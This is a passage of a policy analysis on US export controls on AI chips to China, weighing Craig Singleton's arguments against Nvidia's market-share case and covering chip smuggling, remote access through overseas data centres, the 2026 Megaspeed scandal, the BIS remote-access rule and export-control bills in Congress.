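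The other part, about software, is stronger. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a program to another company's chips takes a lot of engineering work, so developers stay with Nvidia as long as they can buy its chips. If they have to move to Huawei, they find and fix faults in its software, which makes it easier for the next company to move. They then have little reason to return to Nvidia, and Huawei can offer the improved software and its chips to customers abroad.

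Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also warned that month of "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek moved to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek announced the move six days later, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*.

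David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had backed H200 sales to bring American competition into Huawei's home market. But within a week of Trump's announcement, he was unsure it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

The fall in Nvidia's share is also poor evidence of the effect of US controls alone. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but was issuing licences again by August. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. So by the time Huang put the share at zero, Beijing was blocking chips that Washington was willing to license.

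### Singleton's answer, and the evidence for it

Singleton replied on the August 2025 podcast that export controls "do work". According to Export Compliance Daily, he said they target the choke points that will decide the AI race and steer American technology away from the Chinese military and other high-risk users. He also said they raise costs for China and stretch "its innovation timelines", but did not estimate by how much.

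Singleton made one concession, that the Biden administration "maybe in certain cases overthought some of those questions". The discussion was about Biden's complex chip rules, especially the AI diffusion rule, which had limited how many advanced chips many other countries could buy, so he conceded little about China. He thought opinion had since swung too far towards the belief that controls don't work.

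Chinese companies have repeatedly said they are short of chips. In December 2025, Democratic senators cited DeepSeek's statement that its lack of advanced US-designed chips was its biggest challenge in competing with American AI companies. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to persuade a government to allow imports, so their reported orders for two million H200s are better evidence, as is Beijing's decision to admit some of them in July. When Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*).

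Huawei could not fill the gap. IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from the equivalent of 40,000 to 146,000 B300s, or 1% to 4% of what American companies produced. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected a fall from 146,000 to 62,000, while Bloomberg expected a rise from 95,000 to 160,000. These forecasts date from October 2025, and Huawei may have done better since.

Output is low because US and allied controls restrict the machines that China needs to make processors and high-bandwidth memory, which supports Singleton's point about choke points. Reportedly, 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Blackwell chips. IFP estimated that China's own memory production in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. It also noted that every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained Taiwanese processor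 dies and South Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

This is a good answer to the financial part of the market-share argument, because an extra Nvidia sale doesn't take a customer from Huawei if Huawei can sell every chip it makes. It is a weaker answer on software, because DeepSeek can improve Huawei's tools even if Huawei has few chips to sell. But DeepSeek announced its move four months after Trump approved the H200, so permission to sell was evidently not enough to prevent it. Huang could fairly reply that the earlier restrictions had already done the damage, and that no H200s had arrived by then.

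The shortage after December 2025 is less clear evidence for Singleton, because it was partly Beijing's choice. If all the chips Washington had licensed by May 2026 were H200s, their combined processing power would have equalled that of about 230,000 B300s, more than the highest of those forecasts for Huawei's total output that year. Beijing kept nearly all of them out until the summer. US controls still explain why China had no good substitute at home, but not why companies with licences had to wait.

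It is also hard to say how much the controls slowed Chinese AI. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about five times in 2025, but that figure measures equipment, not the quality of the models trained on it. After a classified briefing in April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen said the controls had strengthened America's advantage, but they gave no figures (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Chinese users also gain access to chips despite the controls. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Those who use Nvidia chips this way still work with Nvidia's software, whatever the company's official market share.

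Beijing's handling of the H200 is a bigger problem for the market-share argument than any of these estimates. Sales can weaken Huawei only if Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, and Beijing decides whether they may. When it did let them take delivery, it told them to keep the chips outside the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Many could go to Hong Kong, where engineers on the mainland can use them over network links. China therefore got extra computing power while Huawei kept its protected market. Singleton's December 2025 remark that Beijing "still has to let them in" points towards this objection, but he used it only to question whether the chips would arrive.

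## The November 2026 Nvidia scandal and Singleton's call for tighter controls

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. US officials suspect the former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

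The board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after 11 days away and what Nvidia described as input from senior levels of the US government. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him. Huang has denied sharing confidential information with the executive, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also told Congress that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026).

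The more useful evidence for export controls concerns how Nvidia checked its customers. On 2 December its top lawyer, Tim Teter, answered lawmakers' questions under oath for more than nine hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance and that Teter had said it "really wasn't him". Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game company. Both remarks appear in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). They are lawmakers' accounts of private interviews, but Nvidia has responded by setting up a board committee on export controls and seeking a chief compliance officer, a new post, which suggests that there was a gap.

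### What Singleton asked for

Singleton published an op-ed on 10 November, two days before Huang resigned, headlined "The Huang honey-trap scandal sends a message about chip-export controls". In a two-sentence summary, FDD writes that Democrats and Republicans disagree on nearly everything but should work together to keep China from winning the AI race. Singleton also took part in an FDD podcast on 13 November, but its announced subject was the coming APEC and ASEAN summits.

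That day his colleagues Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin asked, in an article Singleton did not co-write, whether this was the most serious scandal of the Trump era. They wrote that it would be a grave breach of national security if the executive had been channelling chips to China and the administration had ignored it.

The April 2026 briefing that Singleton gave with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute is a better guide to what he wanted from Congress. Singleton said there that export controls "only bite if China can't shop around", and warned that bargaining over them could turn a long-term advantage into a "short-term diplomatic giveaway". He also wanted Congress to treat distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a way around export controls. The two briefers said that BIS lacked technical staff, that companies could treat its fines as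 a cost of doing business, and that insiders had little reason to report violations. FDD Action recommended bills to deal with these gaps, including the following:

| Bill | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Buyers moving chips to places the US has not authorised |
| BIS STRENGTH Act | Too little technical capacity at BIS |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Too little reward for insiders who report smuggling |
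| ECRA Penalty Increase Act | Fines too small to deter |
| Statute of Limitations Extension Act | Too little time to unravel a smuggling network |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation of American models |
| MATCH Act | Dutch chipmaking machines already in China |

### Smuggling and remote access

Megaspeed matters to this debate because it illustrates the two main ways in which Chinese companies get restricted chips without a licence.

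Remote access is the simpler of the two. A company outside China buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and rents them to a Chinese company, whose engineers use them over the internet. Until November this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba this way. Grunewald points out that Megaspeed did not look fully independent of Alibaba, which reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

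Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argued that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the US government had chosen, for good reasons. That is a fair defence of the companies that used it. It also means better enforcement alone could not have closed the route.

Smuggling means physically moving banned chips into China, usually through intermediaries in other countries. The evidence that Megaspeed did this is weaker. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses,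 but it did not say how many it had found there.

Other cases have led to criminal charges. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment over more than $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. A Bangkok company reportedly received most of them, and Grunewald estimates that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in Thailand, which has only a few hundred. In August, Taiwan charged nine people over a similar scheme. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found records of 50 shipments of restricted chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth only $13.4 million, so although the records are good evidence of the method, they give little indication of the scale.

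### How much of China's compute comes this way

Grunewald's figure, "probably" almost half of China's AI compute, covers both routes. Researchers have to infer the smuggled part, because smugglers don't publish accounts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusts the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for cases that nobody reported or caught. The second uses the number of black-market sellers that journalists have found and the size of their deals. The two estimates overlap substantially, which is reassuring, though both depend on what reporters happened to uncover.

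The smuggling allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100s' worth of chips by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at roughly 1.2 million H100s. For Grunewald's "almost half" to hold, smuggling and remote access together would have to add about 1.0 to 1.15 million, with 700,000 to 850,000 of that coming from remote access. This is only a rough check, because the dates differ and the 300,000 is a raw count of allegations, but it suggests that China rents most of its hidden compute rather than smuggling it in.

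"Almost half" is best read as "a large share", because the estimate adds remote access to smuggling, and the scale of smuggling is very uncertain. Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). Smuggled chips could have provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10%.

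### What this means for the case against licensed sales

The obvious objection to Singleton is that refusing to license chips achieves little if Chinese companies can rent or smuggle them. The quantities so far support this objection. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the licences by November 2026, less than a third of the number of chips Megaspeed alone had bought.

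But that number was low because Beijing kept the chips out. If all the chips Washington had licensed by May had been H200s, they would have provided nearly three times as much processing power as all the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Licensed sales could therefore have become a bigger source of compute than smuggling, so Singleton's opposition to them still makes sense despite a large black market.

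The April briefers argued that smuggling shows the controls are working, because China would not need a black market if it could buy openly. Smuggling does show that buyers want the chips and can't easily get them, but it doesn't show how much the controls restrict supply, since smugglers could be meeting 5% of China's demand or 90%. Singleton's own standard, that controls should create friction and buy time, requires an estimate of that friction, and neither briefer offered one.

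If Alibaba can rent advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia, refusing to let it buy H200s at home restricts it much less than it seems to. Renting does differ from buying in an important way that supports Singleton's position, because the United States can cut off access to a rented chip, whereas a chip sold to a Chinese company stays in China, as he argued in 2025 when he warned about stockpiles. Even so, anyone who opposes licensed sales because compute is a strategic asset should want limits on rented compute too. In April, Singleton listed cloud infrastructure among the strategic assets behind advanced AI, which is consistent with such limits, but he did not propose a rule on remote access.

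### The November rule

BIS announced on 15 November, within a week of Huang's resignation, that it was restricting remote access (BIS, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to the press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

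The government filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a delay of 90 days.) Two of its parts matter most here:

- A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
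- A supplier also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale.

The first requirement covers remote access. The second mainly helps against smuggling, because BIS can now examine a large order from an unknown company in Bangkok before the servers leave. Neither requirement is a ban, and their effect depends largely on what BIS treats as "significant" and how many licences it grants. Enforcement will also be difficult when the customer is a shell company. C4ADS described Megaspeed as having a web of owners who may have ties to China, and a regulator would have to trace similar ownership to apply the headquarters test.

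The first reported effects were on plans rather than models, with Tencent and Alibaba warning about their expansion. Although companies often exaggerate the cost of new regulations, these two had a reason to play it down because their investors were listening. Nvidia also halted its licensed H200 shipments to China after Huang's resignation, according to Technopolis News. Singleton therefore has what he wanted on direct sales for now, but through a decision that Nvidia could reverse.

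Singleton is not known to have commented on the rule. It fits his call for tighter controls, but an administration can waive or reinterpret a rule it made on its own authority, or trade it away at a summit. He and Fedasiuk had identified this weakness in April and wanted Congress to put the controls into law.

### Congress

Congress was working on export controls before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in late April, while the Chip Security Act was moving through Congress, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. In late October, White House officials were already commenting on measures that might be included in annual policy legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

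The scandal made tighter chip controls politically easier. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing with Huang on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying that Huang had put profits ahead of national security and asking why the government had let him. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* reported that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics also thought tighter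 restrictions had become more likely.

This is close to the bipartisan cooperation Singleton had called for, but the parties still disagree about who is to blame. Warren also blamed the Trump administration, and Democrats will control the House from January, so some of the effort may go into investigating officials instead of passing bills.

### Do tighter rules speed up China's own chips?

*Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues against expanding the controls, partly because they have led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, also said that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in discouraging the controls, but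 the effect they describe is plausible.

The April briefers replied that this gets the order of events backwards, because Xi Jinping's push for technological independence began before nearly all the US controls. Their reply rebuts the claim that the controls caused the push, but not CSIS's argument that the controls accelerated it.

A better reply is that the Chinese government seems set on self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, and Beijing's handling of the H200 supports this. That reply applies less well to Chinese companies. Alibaba rented Nvidia chips abroad, and if it loses that option, some of its spending will probably go to Huawei. The objection is therefore stronger against the remote-access rule than against a refusal to license H200s.

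How much this helps Huawei depends on how many chips it can make. FDD Action's account of the briefing puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, compared with about five million Nvidia Blackwells. Huawei's total is still four times the output that the head of BIS had predicted for that year. In total processing performance, it equals about 166,000 B300s, which is more than the highest estimate IFP had collected.

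The MATCH Act is meant to stop that growth. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML in 2023 and 2024. They now run each wafer through several times to make more advanced chips than the machines were designed for. The machines need constant servicing by ASML's engineers, and the act would make that servicing illegal on the ground that the machines contain American technology. FDD Action expects that Huawei's machines could become useless within a few years. Singleton said the act "targets that seam directly", meaning the gap between American and allied controls that Beijing exploits. Tighter limits on Nvidia's chips would be much easier to defend with the act in force, because Huawei would struggle to supply the customers Nvidia had to turn away.
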